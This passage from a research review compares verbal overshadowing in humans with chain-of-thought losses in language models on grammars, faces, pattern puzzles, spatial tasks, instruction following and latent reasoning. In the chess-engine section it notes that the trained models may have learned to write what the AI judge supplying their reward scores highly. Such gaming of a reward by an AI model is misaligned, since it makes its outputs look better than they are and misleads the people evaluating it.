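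If that is right, the change in taste was a form of interference, although students still had the poster it led them to choose. But even among students who took a painting, those who had given reasons were less satisfied on average. This comparison is shaky because the groups were small and self-selected, but it suggests that choosing a worse poster may not fully explain the lower satisfaction. The course and poster studies extended the jam study to new choices without repeating it, and there seems to be no independent replication of either the jam or the poster result.

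### Skills learned through practice

Flegal and Anderson (2008) first found evidence that skilled golfers can putt worse after describing a putt. They asked 80 golfers to putt until they had holed three balls in a row. The golfers then spent five minutes either describing how they had putted or doing an unrelated verbal task, before trying again to hole three in a row. Among the more skilled half, those who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts as those who had not. Describing it made no significant difference to the less skilled half.

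Lewis and Dawkins (2015), in *Local Navon letter processing affects skilled behaviour*, partly repeated this study. In their first experiment, 20 regular amateur players did a different five-minute task before each of four putting tests. Describing a putt had no significant effect compared with reading a newspaper article. The players also looked at large letters made up of smaller ones, and they needed more attempts after naming the small letters than after naming the large ones. In a second experiment, experienced players putted worse after naming the small letters, describing a putt and even describing a face.

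Neither describing a face nor naming small letters puts the skill of putting into words, so if both can spoil a putt, the harm can't come only from describing the skill badly. It would fit Schooler's processing-shift account better, since each task draws attention to parts before a task that depends on the whole. But direct tests of describing a putt have produced one failure and one success.

Beginners have also putted worse after describing what they did. Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012), in *Novice motor performance*, taught putting to 80 people who had never played golf. Half began 25 centimeters from the hole and gradually moved back, so they rarely missed. The others began at 225 centimeters and moved closer, missing about half their putts. People who keep missing tend to form theories about their mistakes, so this group should have learned more that they could put into words.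 After 160 practice putts, everyone spent three minutes either describing how they had putted or doing a word search, and then took 40 putts from 125 centimeters.

Describing their putting most clearly harmed people who had missed often while learning, although the researchers had expected it to harm those who relied on feel the most. Among people who had missed often, those who did the word search holed 5.5 more putts than in their last round of practice, which had been from farther away, while those who described their putting did not improve significantly. Describing had no significant effect on people who had rarely missed. These results conflict with the view, recounted by Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues, that beginners are at risk when they rely on feel. They aren't strong evidence for the opposite view, because a direct comparison found no significant difference in harm between people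 who had missed often and those who had rarely missed.

Experts don't always play worse when they think about their technique. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran found that expert golfers who deliberately adjusted their stroke holed as many putts as usual, although the timing of the stroke changed. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* had golfers think aloud as they putted and concluded that skilled players rely on more refined planning and analysis. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson suggests that professionals who have spent years talking about their game may be less vulnerable to harm from explaining it. The connoisseurs who could describe a wine without harming their memory of it fit this idea, but none of these golf studies tested professionals who had practiced talking about putting.

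Psychologists have looked for the same effect in artificial grammars, which are hidden rules for making strings of letters. After memorizing some of the strings, people can often tell whether new ones follow the rules, but they struggle to state the rules. In one experiment, half the participants tried to state the rules after memorizing the strings, and they did significantly worse on a transfer task. They had learned something about the rules, and trying to state them got in the way of using it. The researchers called their evidence preliminary, and it carries less weight than the replicated results on faces.

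### The case for explaining

Teachers often ask students to explain what they are learning, which tends to help. In a 1994 study, Chi and colleagues asked eighth graders to read a text about the circulatory system and explain each sentence to themselves. These students learned more than others who read the text twice. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues found that prompts to self-explain improve learning on average. According to Williams and colleagues, explaining likely helps by keeping students engaged, revealing gaps in their knowledge and helping them connect new facts with what they already believe. It can also help children apply what they have learned to new problems.

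Explaining may improve people's general understanding but weaken their grasp of details. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Needham and Begg (1991) in which some people explained the solutions to riddle-like problems and others memorized them. The explainers were better at solving new problems of the same kind but worse at remembering the examples they had studied. In a study by Berthold and colleagues (2011), a prompt to explain the concepts behind a topic improved students' grasp of those concepts but made them worse at learning the procedures. Kuhn and Katz (2009) found that students who had explained causal claims were later more likely to defend such claims by describing a plausible mechanism, while ignoring evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together.

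A school lesson usually has a general principle behind it, and students who grasp the principle don't need to remember every example. But in the vehicle task, people needed the details of individual examples. Explaining may also make little difference if students would find the principle anyway, perhaps because the teaching is good, or if they know too little to come up with a sensible hypothesis.

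In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best reviewed experiments that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. On average, thinking aloud had no effect on accuracy, but people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. So Ericsson and Simon were right that asking for explanations changes performance, but it usually improves it. The insight experiments are an exception, and an average across many tasks can't rule out harm on a few kinds of problem.

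### Predictions for language models

If explaining affects models as it affects people, it should hurt them under particular conditions. The vehicle experiment also shows that researchers should compare a model that explains its answers with one that writes a similar amount of text without giving reasons, as well as with one that answers immediately. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of writing more text.

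- Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on the same labeled examples, most of which follow a simple rule, and one copy also learns to explain each label. That copy should take longer to learn the exceptions and should more often apply the rule to them, even when it later answers without explaining. If the rule has no exceptions, it should be at least as accurate, but it may still learn less about the individual examples.

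- Explaining should do most harm where a model performs well but can't describe its method, and little where it can state one that works. Teaching the model a better vocabulary for the task should reduce the harm.

- On most problems, writing down intermediate results should be safer than giving reasons. The likeliest exceptions are problems in which the obvious approach fails and the model has to recall a fact that the wording doesn't suggest. On those, any running commentary may lower accuracy, and telling the model to try another approach shouldn't fix it.

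- A model that gives reasons before ranking several options should favor those whose merits are easy to state. The shift should disappear without the request for reasons if a prompt caused it, but it may persist if training did.

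## Do models get worse on the tasks where deliberation hurts people?

Asking a model to write out its steps either helps or makes little difference on most kinds of question. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answering from 110 papers. On average, the chain of thought added 14 percentage points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve), 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic. On everything else, models scored 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed much the same pattern.

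An average gain close to zero can hide large losses on particular tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such losses by picking six tasks from the psychology literature on which verbal thinking had made people perform worse. They built larger versions of these tasks for models, then compared prompting the models to answer immediately with prompting them to reason first.

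Three models attempted all six tasks. Each cell in the table shows the result for direct answers, then the result for answers after a chain of thought. The results are accuracies, except in the vehicles task, where they are the number of passes through the list that the model needed (fewer is better).

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 88% / 64% | 66% / 68% | 71% / 63% |
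| Matching faces | 64% / 51% | 98% / 95% | 44% / 30% |
| Vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 / 12.5 passes | 2.3 / 6.4 passes | 2.4 / 5.5 passes |
| Contradictory statements (largest set) | 53% / 94% | 65% / 68% | 63% / 59% |
| Tilting glasses | 38% / 40% | 42% / 38% | 42% / 38% |
| Choosing an apartment | 61% / 63% | 64% / 76% | 55% / 64% |

### Three tasks with large losses

Trying to state the rules of an artificial grammar can make people worse at using them. Liu and colleagues generated 100 such grammars. For each one, they showed a model 15 valid strings and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half the new strings did, and the rest had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%.

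Of the eight models tested under both prompts, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly worse with reasoning. GPT-4o's score dropped by 23 points. The paper also reports a 36-point gap between o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and GPT-4o answering directly (58% against 94% on a subset of the problems), but this is weaker evidence because it compares different models.

With reasoning, every model scored between 52% and 68%, regardless of its score without reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most because it had scored highest without reasoning. In one transcript, the first rule it listed was that every string had seven letters, and it rejected a valid string for having six, although nine of the 15 examples it was given had fewer than seven. Telling GPT-4o to look for pairs of neighboring letters, a sensible method for this task, raised its accuracy with reasoning only to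 68%.

The face task used 500 sets of artificial portraits. A model saw one face and had to pick out the same person from five portraits, all of which fit the same description of age, race, gender, eyes and hair. All six models scored lower with reasoning, five of them significantly. Two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing both with and without reasoning, so their results mean little.

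This is a loose copy of the bank-robbery experiment, because the first face stays in the model's input and the model doesn't have to remember it. The explanation that words are too coarse also fits the results poorly. If the harm arose because one description fitted every face, it should shrink when the faces differ in hair or age, as it did in the small neural network built by Hatano and colleagues. But when Liu and colleagues tried 100 sets of that kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, a bigger drop than with the lookalikes. In a conference poster, they instead suggest something like Schooler's processing-shift account, in which verbal thinking directs attention to individual features. In the transcript they published, GPT-4o matched two pictures by ear shape and hairstyle, and picked the wrong person.

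The vehicle task closely follows the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but it uses license plates instead of colors and keeps the whole history in the model's input. The human participants explained each answer after learning it, whereas the models reasoned before each guess.

With reasoning, GPT-4o did better than usual on the first pass, when it had only a general rule to go on. It then leveled off at about eight correct out of ten, the same share of vehicles that fit the climate rule. Without reasoning, it usually had all ten right by the third pass. Making the plates more informative didn't help. Even when every plate in one class was marked 0 and every plate in the other 1, GPT-4o with reasoning failed to reach a perfect pass within seven attempts in 29 of 30 trials.

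A more explicit prompt did solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on the license plate and check whether it had seen the same one before, its second pass was perfect in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. Looking up a license plate is easy to put into words, so the earlier failures happened because the model's written reasoning led it to the wrong strategy, not because writing blocked a skill that language can't express.

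### Three tasks without them

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people became worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. Liu and colleagues built 3,216 problems from pairs of claims. Each problem began with "If A, then it is always the case that B", followed by either "A, but not B", which contradicts it, or "not B", which doesn't. On the largest set of problems, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 41 percentage points and Llama 3.1 70B's from 56% to 82%. Prompting the models to explain first why the second statement could be true, as people had done, gave very similar results.

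The researchers' explanation is that the people had no training in logic, whereas the models' training data includes a great deal of it. That explanation is incomplete, because Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each lost about four or five points on the same set. Both started well above the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o and Llama started close to it and so had little accuracy above chance to lose by reasoning in words.

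In the next task, from Schwartz and Black, people saw two glasses of different shapes, one partly full, and judged how much water the other would need to start pouring at the same angle. They did better when they imagined tilting the glasses than when they reasoned in words. The models saw a picture with four possible levels marked. Without reasoning, all five models scored between 35% and 42%, compared with 25% for guessing, and reasoning didn't significantly change any model's score. Liu and colleagues think the models lack the experience of movement that people draw on. With only 100 problems, the test could also have missed a modest drop in accuracy.

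In the last human experiment, Dijksterhuis (2004) showed people 48 facts about four apartments, each for four seconds. People who then did a distracting task chose better apartments than people who thought the choice over. The models received 80 facts about each apartment, along with how much the tenant cared about each fact, and could consult all of this while answering. The task was therefore largely adding up scores, which chain of thought is good for. Reasoning improved both Claude models' results by 9 to 12 points. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to do much worse with reasoning, falling from 43% to about 10%, but mostly because it often gave no answer.

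### A rule for predicting harm

Liu and colleagues propose two steps for finding tasks where a chain of thought will hurt a model's performance. The first is to look for tasks that people do worse when they think verbally, and the second is to ask whether what limits people on those tasks also limits the model. For example, words describe faces badly for both people and models. But the trouble people have remembering the details of four apartments doesn't affect a model that has all the details in its input.

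To check that the first step does better than chance, they compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the older results, and none had as large an average loss as their own 50. This is a weak test, because the older results include many mathematical benchmarks, where reasoning nearly always helps. The 50 results also come from only six tasks, so they aren't 50 independent successes for the rule.

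The second step is easier to apply once the results are known. Before seeing them, someone could have argued that models trained on text have no special ability to recognize faces, so deliberation would not hurt them on the face task either. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the last three tasks so much may have removed the harm. Deliberation might have hurt the model on an apartment task in which it forgot some of the facts.

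The scores fit a simpler rule suggested by the human experiments, that verbalizing does the most harm when a model performs well but can't describe a good method. GPT-4o was good at judging strings but bad at stating their rules, so reasoning hurt its performance. It was bad at spotting contradictions without reasoning but could describe a good method, so reasoning helped.

### Finding a pattern from examples

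The losses on artificial grammars extend to other tasks that require finding a pattern in examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles in which a model is given a few inputs with their outputs and has to produce the output for a new input. Some puzzles used grids of symbols, and others used lists of numbers or translations into an invented language. Direct answers were on average 5 points more accurate than answers with a chain of thought, a large difference given how hard the puzzles were. More elaborate methods did even worse. Tree-of-thought prompting, where the model explores several lines of reasoning, was nearly 10 points less accurate than direct answers. In the two sets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, more examples widened the gap.

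Zheng and colleagues then tested two skills separately and found that models were worse at stating the rule behind a puzzle than at applying the correct rule when given it. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that chain of thought helps mainly with carrying out a calculation rather than planning it. Written steps work well when the model already knows which steps to take, but badly when it has to discover the rule first.

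Models also got answers right after stating the wrong rule. On one of the invented languages, they both found and applied the right rule only 5% of the time, yet 17% of their answers after a chain of thought were correct. Zheng and colleagues conclude that nonverbal pattern recognition continues during the written reasoning and often produces the right answer when that reasoning fails. Their evidence is indirect, because they counted a nonverbal success whenever the same model solved the same puzzle in a separate run without reasoning. Still, among correct answers, cases where only the direct run was right were 3.6 to 7.5 times as common as cases where only the written rule was right.

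Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found a similar mismatch between the curves models predicted and how they described them. They gave models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value at other inputs, one per prompt, without written reasoning. The separate answers often formed a smooth curve. The researchers then showed a model the same points and asked it to describe the pattern, choose a label such as "linear increasing" or "bell-shaped", and rate its confidence. In some trials, the model's predictions formed a rising line but it called the pattern unclear. In one trial, it called a visibly rising pattern "linear decreasing".

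Lei and Cooper point out that naming a curve's shape is a different problem from predicting one value, because it requires combining all the points into a single judgment. "Unclear" is also a defensible answer when many curves would fit the points, though "decreasing" isn't. They show only example trials, some of which the model labeled correctly, and don't report how often it did so overall. They also didn't ask the model to describe the curve before predicting, so the experiment can't show that describing it makes the predictions worse. But they did find that the model can produce a pattern it can't reliably name, which is the condition under which that harm becomes likely.

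*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It used functions that work in both directions, so that if 3 goes to 7, then 7 goes to 3. When the examples strongly suggested this pattern, GPT-4o gave the right answer a 98.7% probability as its next token. When it reasoned step by step, it missed the pattern and guessed. The paper calls this result suggestive, since it rests on one prompt and a small sample.

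### Pictures and space

Reasoning in prose also does little to help models answer questions about physical space. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos, and found that chain of thought and two related methods failed to improve accuracy. Models did judge distances better when they first produced a map of the scene. They have to output the map too, so the problem may be the kind of description rather than the need to produce one.

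Later results vary by model. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several reasoning prompts consistently helped Google's Gemini on VSI-Bench but barely helped Alibaba's Qwen, and sometimes hurt it. The paper suggests that Gemini benefits because its developers trained it on step-by-step instructions. The paper's own method, which has the model write a structured description of the scene's geometry, improved every model tested. This gives some support to the prediction, based on people, that a better vocabulary should reduce the harm from verbalizing.

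The broadest survey is more negative. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that step-by-step prompting consistently lowered accuracy. When they removed the pictures, the models still described visual details, apparently guessing from the wording of the question. If models also do this when a picture is present, their reasoning may draw on what such scenes usually contain instead of what the picture shows.

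### Do newer models still get worse?

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and nobody appears to have rerun the six tasks on the leading models of 2026. Even in 2024 the harm was uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost no accuracy on the grammar task and only 3 points on the face task, but it needed almost three times as many passes to learn the vehicles.

Zheng and colleagues found little sign that training a model to reason at length fixes the problem. On three of their puzzle sets, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 averaged 26.8%, while V3, an ordinary model from the same company, scored 26.5% without writing any reasoning and with less than a tenth of the tokens. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, did clearly worse than V3.

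The 2026 evidence comes from other tasks and is mixed:

- *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on the characters in strings, with their thinking mode switched on and off. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at some tasks, including one on palindromes, and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.
- *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2. The paper explains this by calling LogiQA2 a pattern-matching task, which is an odd description of a set of logic questions.
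- *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what other people believe. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on a second, and worse in most comparisons on a third.

Only the first of these holds the model fixed. In the other two, the reasoning models had different training, so the results don't distinguish interference from a lasting loss.

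If reasoning weakens what a model has learned from statistics alone, it might also weaken stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result to examine this possibility, using word-association tests. Reasoning reduced social bias but affected non-social associations differently, which a general weakening of implicit knowledge would not easily explain.

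The losses still occur, but their size varies a good deal between models, and nobody knows how large they would be for current models on the original six tasks.

### Could something else explain the losses?

Besides having the model put its thinking into words, a chain of thought adds text between the question and the answer, gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and usually requires a different prompt. Any of these could lower accuracy, even on a task that doesn't depend on a nonverbal skill.

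Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of extra text by having models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. They also moved the model's own reasoning in front of the examples, so that nothing separated the examples from the answer. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but direct answers were still better. On two of the puzzle sets, reasoning lowered accuracy more than even longer stretches of filler did. So some of the loss comes from the distance between the examples and the answer, and some of the rest comes from the content of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues ran no such comparison, so nobody knows how much of the loss on their tasks comes from extra text.

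The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Researchers disagree about why. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the fall to the limited capacity of the model's attention, while a rival explanation is that each step adds some chance of error. The same paper cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones, but hard questions could cause both the length and the errors.

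This kind of drift probably doesn't explain most of the losses described here. Liu and colleagues capped the reasoning at 1,000 tokens on the three tasks with large losses, and the reasoning in the puzzle experiments was typically 150 to 500 tokens long. The cap didn't apply to o1-preview, so drift could partly explain why it did so badly.

The possibility that the prompt changes the task is harder to rule out. In the vehicle experiment, the reasoning prompt also invited the model to guess and explain itself if it was unsure, which may have encouraged it to look for a general reason. Models whose thinking can be switched on and off allow a cleaner test. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) uses Qwen3, whose prompt is the same in both modes apart from an empty block where the thinking would go. The losses in *SyntaxBench* also appeared when researchers switched thinking on in the same model, so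 thinking can hurt performance even when the question isn't reworded.

But thinking can change how a model understands a question even when the wording stays the same. *Entertain, then Cancel* found that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" more literally. In conversation, "some of the students passed" usually suggests not all of them did, but logically, they all may have. If a test's answer key uses the conversational reading, the literal one would count as a mistake.

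### Harm with nothing nonverbal at stake

Instructions such as "use no commas" or "write at least 400 words" are entirely verbal, and following them doesn't require a skill the model can't describe. Yet Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that reasoning first made models worse at following them. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, 13 of 14 models lost accuracy. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 59%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed. On a second benchmark with more complex instructions, every model did worse, though sometimes only slightly.

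The researchers read the cases where reasoning had made a difference. It helped with strict formats and unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model's reasoning focused on planning the content and left out a simple limit, or when the model added a helpful explanation or translation that broke the rules.

Li and colleagues also measured how much attention models gave to the words of the instruction while writing the answer. Attention was usually lower after a chain of thought, and in a small Qwen model it fell further when reasoning hurt. Some drop is inevitable because the model divides a fixed amount of attention over more text. The larger drop in the failures suggests that distraction contributed to them, but doesn't prove it. The length of the reasoning was not meaningfully related to how well the models followed instructions.

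More writing sometimes reversed the drop in scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.5% on IFEval without reasoning and 79.5% with it, but 87.6% when it reviewed its reasoning and answer in a second step. This review often lowered the scores of small models, and on the harder benchmark it also lowered the scores of most larger models.

These losses are interference, but they have little in common with verbal overshadowing. The loss on the vehicle task may be of the same kind, because a reminder to check the license plate was enough to fix it. The grammars and the pattern puzzles are better evidence that words disrupt something nonverbal. On those tasks, models did well without reasoning but stated poor rules when they had to reason. On some puzzles, they did worse after reasoning than after reciting a sonnet.

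## What is gained and lost when reasoning has to pass through text?

Putting reasoning into words might disrupt nonverbal computation because a network works with thousands of numbers at a time, and each token carries very little of that information. But writing also lets a model solve problems that no single forward pass can.

### How much fits in a token?

A choice among *V* equally likely items carries log₂ *V* bits of information, so one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 equally likely tokens carries about 17 bits. Real tokens usually carry less, because the text before them makes some choices much more likely than others.

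*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares the size of a token with that of the activations at one position. If the activations consist of 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, they take up 40,960 bits, about 2,400 times as much as a 17-bit token.

That figure measures storage, and the network can use far less of it. Many combinations of numbers never occur, some numbers largely repeat what others hold, and later layers can't tell very similar values apart. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) therefore counts only the effective coordinates, *d*, and the number of values the network can distinguish in each, *B*:

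usable bits = *d* × log₂ *B*

Suppose 100 of the 2,560 numbers varied independently and the network could distinguish four values of each. The total would be 100 × 2 = 200 bits, or about 12 tokens. This formula gives an upper bound, because it assumes that every combination of values can occur.

In practice, a vector can still hold more than a token. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained models to store each intermediate result in a single vector instead of writing it out digit by digit. The models kept most of their accuracy on multiplication but did worse on another kind of problem, where the vectors had to hold larger numbers.

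Comparing one token with one vector also leaves out attention. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) formalizes the standard design, in which a model can still read the activations at every earlier position while it writes. The 17-bit limit applies only when a result from the top layers has to return to the bottom layers for more computation. GPT-4o could therefore attend to its activations for the pictures while it reasoned about faces, which is another reason to doubt that the coarseness of words explains its worse performance on that task.

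*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds activations back into the network during generation. The base model often wrote shorter reasoning on math problems as a result, so some of the text that models normally write may serve only to carry results forward. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. The paper suggests that the tuning examples, which spell out every step, taught the model to spell out steps whether or not it needed to.

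### What text makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens. The answer depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input, *n*:

- With no intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems that suit a shallow circuit. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, it can't reliably determine whether a route connects two points in a large network of one-way streets.
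- If the number of tokens grows with the logarithm of *n*, little changes. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
- If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can imitate any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a tractable problem.

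The proofs treat the text as a computer's working memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, describes how each token records one step of the machine being simulated, and how the transformer uses the earlier tokens to reconstruct the machine's state and memory contents. The proofs apply to idealized transformers and show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

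On a shuffling task used by He and colleagues, transformers that wrote no steps could follow the arrangement for about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Models trained to write only some of the intermediate arrangements did no better than guessing. The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, a similar task in words, in which it had to work out an object's orientation after several rotations. With four rotations, it was right 62% of the time, but no more than 3% when they replaced its reasoning with filler of the same length.

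Text also leaves a record that doesn't change as the model works. On mathematics benchmarks, He et al. shuffled the sentences of a finished chain of thought and found that accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain.

A less obvious benefit of passing reasoning through text is that it rounds away small errors. If a model passes a vector from one step to the next, a small error in the vector goes with it and may grow. Choosing a token discards the error, as long as the right token still gets the highest score. Digital copies degrade less than analog ones for the same reason. But an error large enough to change the choice puts a wrong token in the text, and the token doesn't carry forward any information it leaves unexpressed.

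Models that pass vectors instead of text between steps seem prone to drift. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that training becomes unstable in two such methods as the number of steps rises, until the vectors are nearly identical and no longer carry distinct meanings. Tying each vector to a written step during training helps. According to *TARPO* (2026), activations fed straight back into the network often don't resemble its usual input, so most recent methods use blends of token embeddings instead. Neither finding isolates the effect of rounding vectors to tokens, but both suggest that staying close to the vocabulary keeps long computations stable.

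### Does the content matter, or only the length?

A longer text gives a model more forward passes before it has to answer, and the extra passes might help whatever the text is about. Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate the two in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*

One study had 25 models answer the same questions many times. From each model's attempts, it paired a short chain of thought with one that was at least 1.5 times as long and followed the same plan, as judged by another AI model. Without this control, longer reasoning tends to look harmful, because models write more when they have difficulty with a question.

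With the plan held fixed, the length of the text made almost no difference to most reasoning models' accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 13 models from a range of developers were 0.5 percentage points less accurate with the longer text (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.0). A family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output gained 1.9 points. Models without reasoning training showed no clear gain on MATH-500, but two gained 5 and 8 points on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

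The extra text helped when it included checks, such as substituting an answer back into the problem. Restating or elaborating a step was equally common whether the longer attempt did better or worse than the shorter one.

In a second set of experiments, Wang and Reid had a model rewrite the reasoning in concise and wordy versions, hid the numbers, and gave the results to four models to complete. The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, although many of the individual differences could be due to chance. In a related test on six models, they padded the concise version with fluent but irrelevant text. Accuracy with padding was close to that of the concise version, while elaboration of similar length raised accuracy 2 to 25 points above padding. The first set of experiments is more convincing because the models would not have written texts like these themselves.

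Both sets of results suggest that the content of the text matters. The theory would predict this, because filler adds no sequential steps. The results don't show that a model could succeed without a plan, because every pair of attempts included a complete plan.

### A chess engine described in words

If the content of a text matters, what it leaves out matters too. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured one such loss in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*. They paired the language model Qwen3-14B with Lc0, a neural network that plays chess far better than any language model but produces no language.

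They built two versions of the pair. In both, the language model could read the board, try out moves and query the engine about any position. A query returned about 150 tokens of text listing the engine's preferred moves, their probabilities and its evaluations. In one version, the language model received only this text. In the other, it also received the 1,024 activations from the engine's second-to-last layer. A small network converted these into 32 vectors, which the language model read as if they were tokens.

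Training took place in two stages, and the engine's weights stayed fixed in both. In the first, the researchers also kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network, using 5 million chess positions, until the language model could name the engine's preferred moves from the vectors. The text-only version had no such network to train. In the second stage, both versions went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model based on how well it did each task.

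The six tasks need both chess skill and some understanding of people. One task was to predict the move that a human of a given rating would play, which often isn't the best move. A second repeated this for unusual games, such as those between grandmasters or with little time left on the clock. The table below gives two figures where the paper's own tables disagree.

| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and activations |
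|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a human's move | Moves matched | 45% | 53% |
| Predict a human's move in unusual games | Moves matched | 39% | 49% or 57% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Correlation with players' results | 0.45 | 0.67 or 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by interest | Correlation with players' votes | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | Word overlap with human explanations (0 to 100) | 33 | 46 or 50 |
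| Commentate on a whole game | Score from an AI judge (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Harini and colleagues call this gap the "verbalization debt". It was smallest for predicting moves in ordinary games, where the engine's list of good moves already gives much of the answer. On puzzle interest, the text-only version had almost no useful information.

The gap widened during training, and by the end the version with activations was earning two to three times as much reward as the text-only version. The text-only version improved at predicting moves and judging difficulty, but its reward stayed nearly flat on interest and commentary. It also came to follow the engine's top recommendation on every task, while the version with activations learned to try a hypothetical move, query the engine again and compare the two positions.

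A larger language model didn't close the gap either. As the model grew from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters (weights), the gap rose from 0.33 to 0.38 to 0.44 on puzzle interest and from 0.29 to 0.32 to 0.35 on commentary. On ordinary move prediction it stayed at 8 or 9 points. But this is a narrow range of sizes. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, scored 0.55 on commentary using the engine's text and no special training, well above the trained text-only model's 0.40. Better language models can evidently get more out of the same kind of text, although GPT-5.1 scored only 0.10 on interest.

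The vectors did more than give the model extra room to compute. When the researchers swapped them for vectors from unrelated positions, performance fell towards the text-only level. Removing the text but keeping the vectors made little difference.

The commentary scores need more caution because the AI judge that produced them also supplied the training reward, so the models may have learned to write what it scores highly. Twelve strong players who compared the commentaries preferred the version with activations in 72% of 180 judgments, which suggests the improvement was real. They saw a bigger difference in insight than in factual accuracy.

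The result depends heavily on the text the engine supplied. This was the same fixed summary for every task, whereas the small network could learn which parts of the engine's state to pass on. A description tailored to the task might have done much better. The text-only version had all the facts about the position, because the engine works everything out from a board that both versions could read, but it lacked the benefit of work the engine had already done. It is also unclear how the language model predicted puzzle interest, since a small network trained directly on the engine's activations as a control couldn't do so at all (a correlation of −0.07).

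The experiment measures a loss in the channel between two systems and does not show damage to either. The engine computed the same things in both versions, and training improved the text-only language model's ordinary move prediction from 39% to 45%. The debt is therefore neither interference nor lasting loss. A model that writes its own chain of thought is also better off than the text-only version, because it can still attend to its own earlier activations.

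### Reasoning without writing

Latent reasoning is meant to keep the extra reasoning steps without writing them out as text. In a method called Coconut, the model takes the activations from its last layer, which it would normally use to choose a token, and feeds them back in as the next input. It does this several times before writing an answer. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), the attraction is that a vector doesn't have to represent a single word, so it could in principle represent several possible next steps and let the model explore them together.

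Coconut models often don't work that way. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examined one on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that require following a chain of links. A model that wrote its reasoning moved along the chain one link at a time. The Coconut model, which started out as an ordinary language model, reached its final answer at the first latent step. Latent steps turned a wrong answer into a right one on only 17 of 500 questions. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) also found that Coconut can solve ProsQA without any reasoning steps, though on grade-school math its vectors encoded intermediate results. It notes that models trained from scratch to reason in vectors explore several paths at once. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites other work in which removing Coconut's vectors, or swapping them between questions, barely changed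 accuracy. A good score from a latent model is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned in its latent steps.

A looped transformer instead runs its layers over the whole input, then feeds the output at every position back in and runs the same layers again. Each loop adds depth without adding weights.

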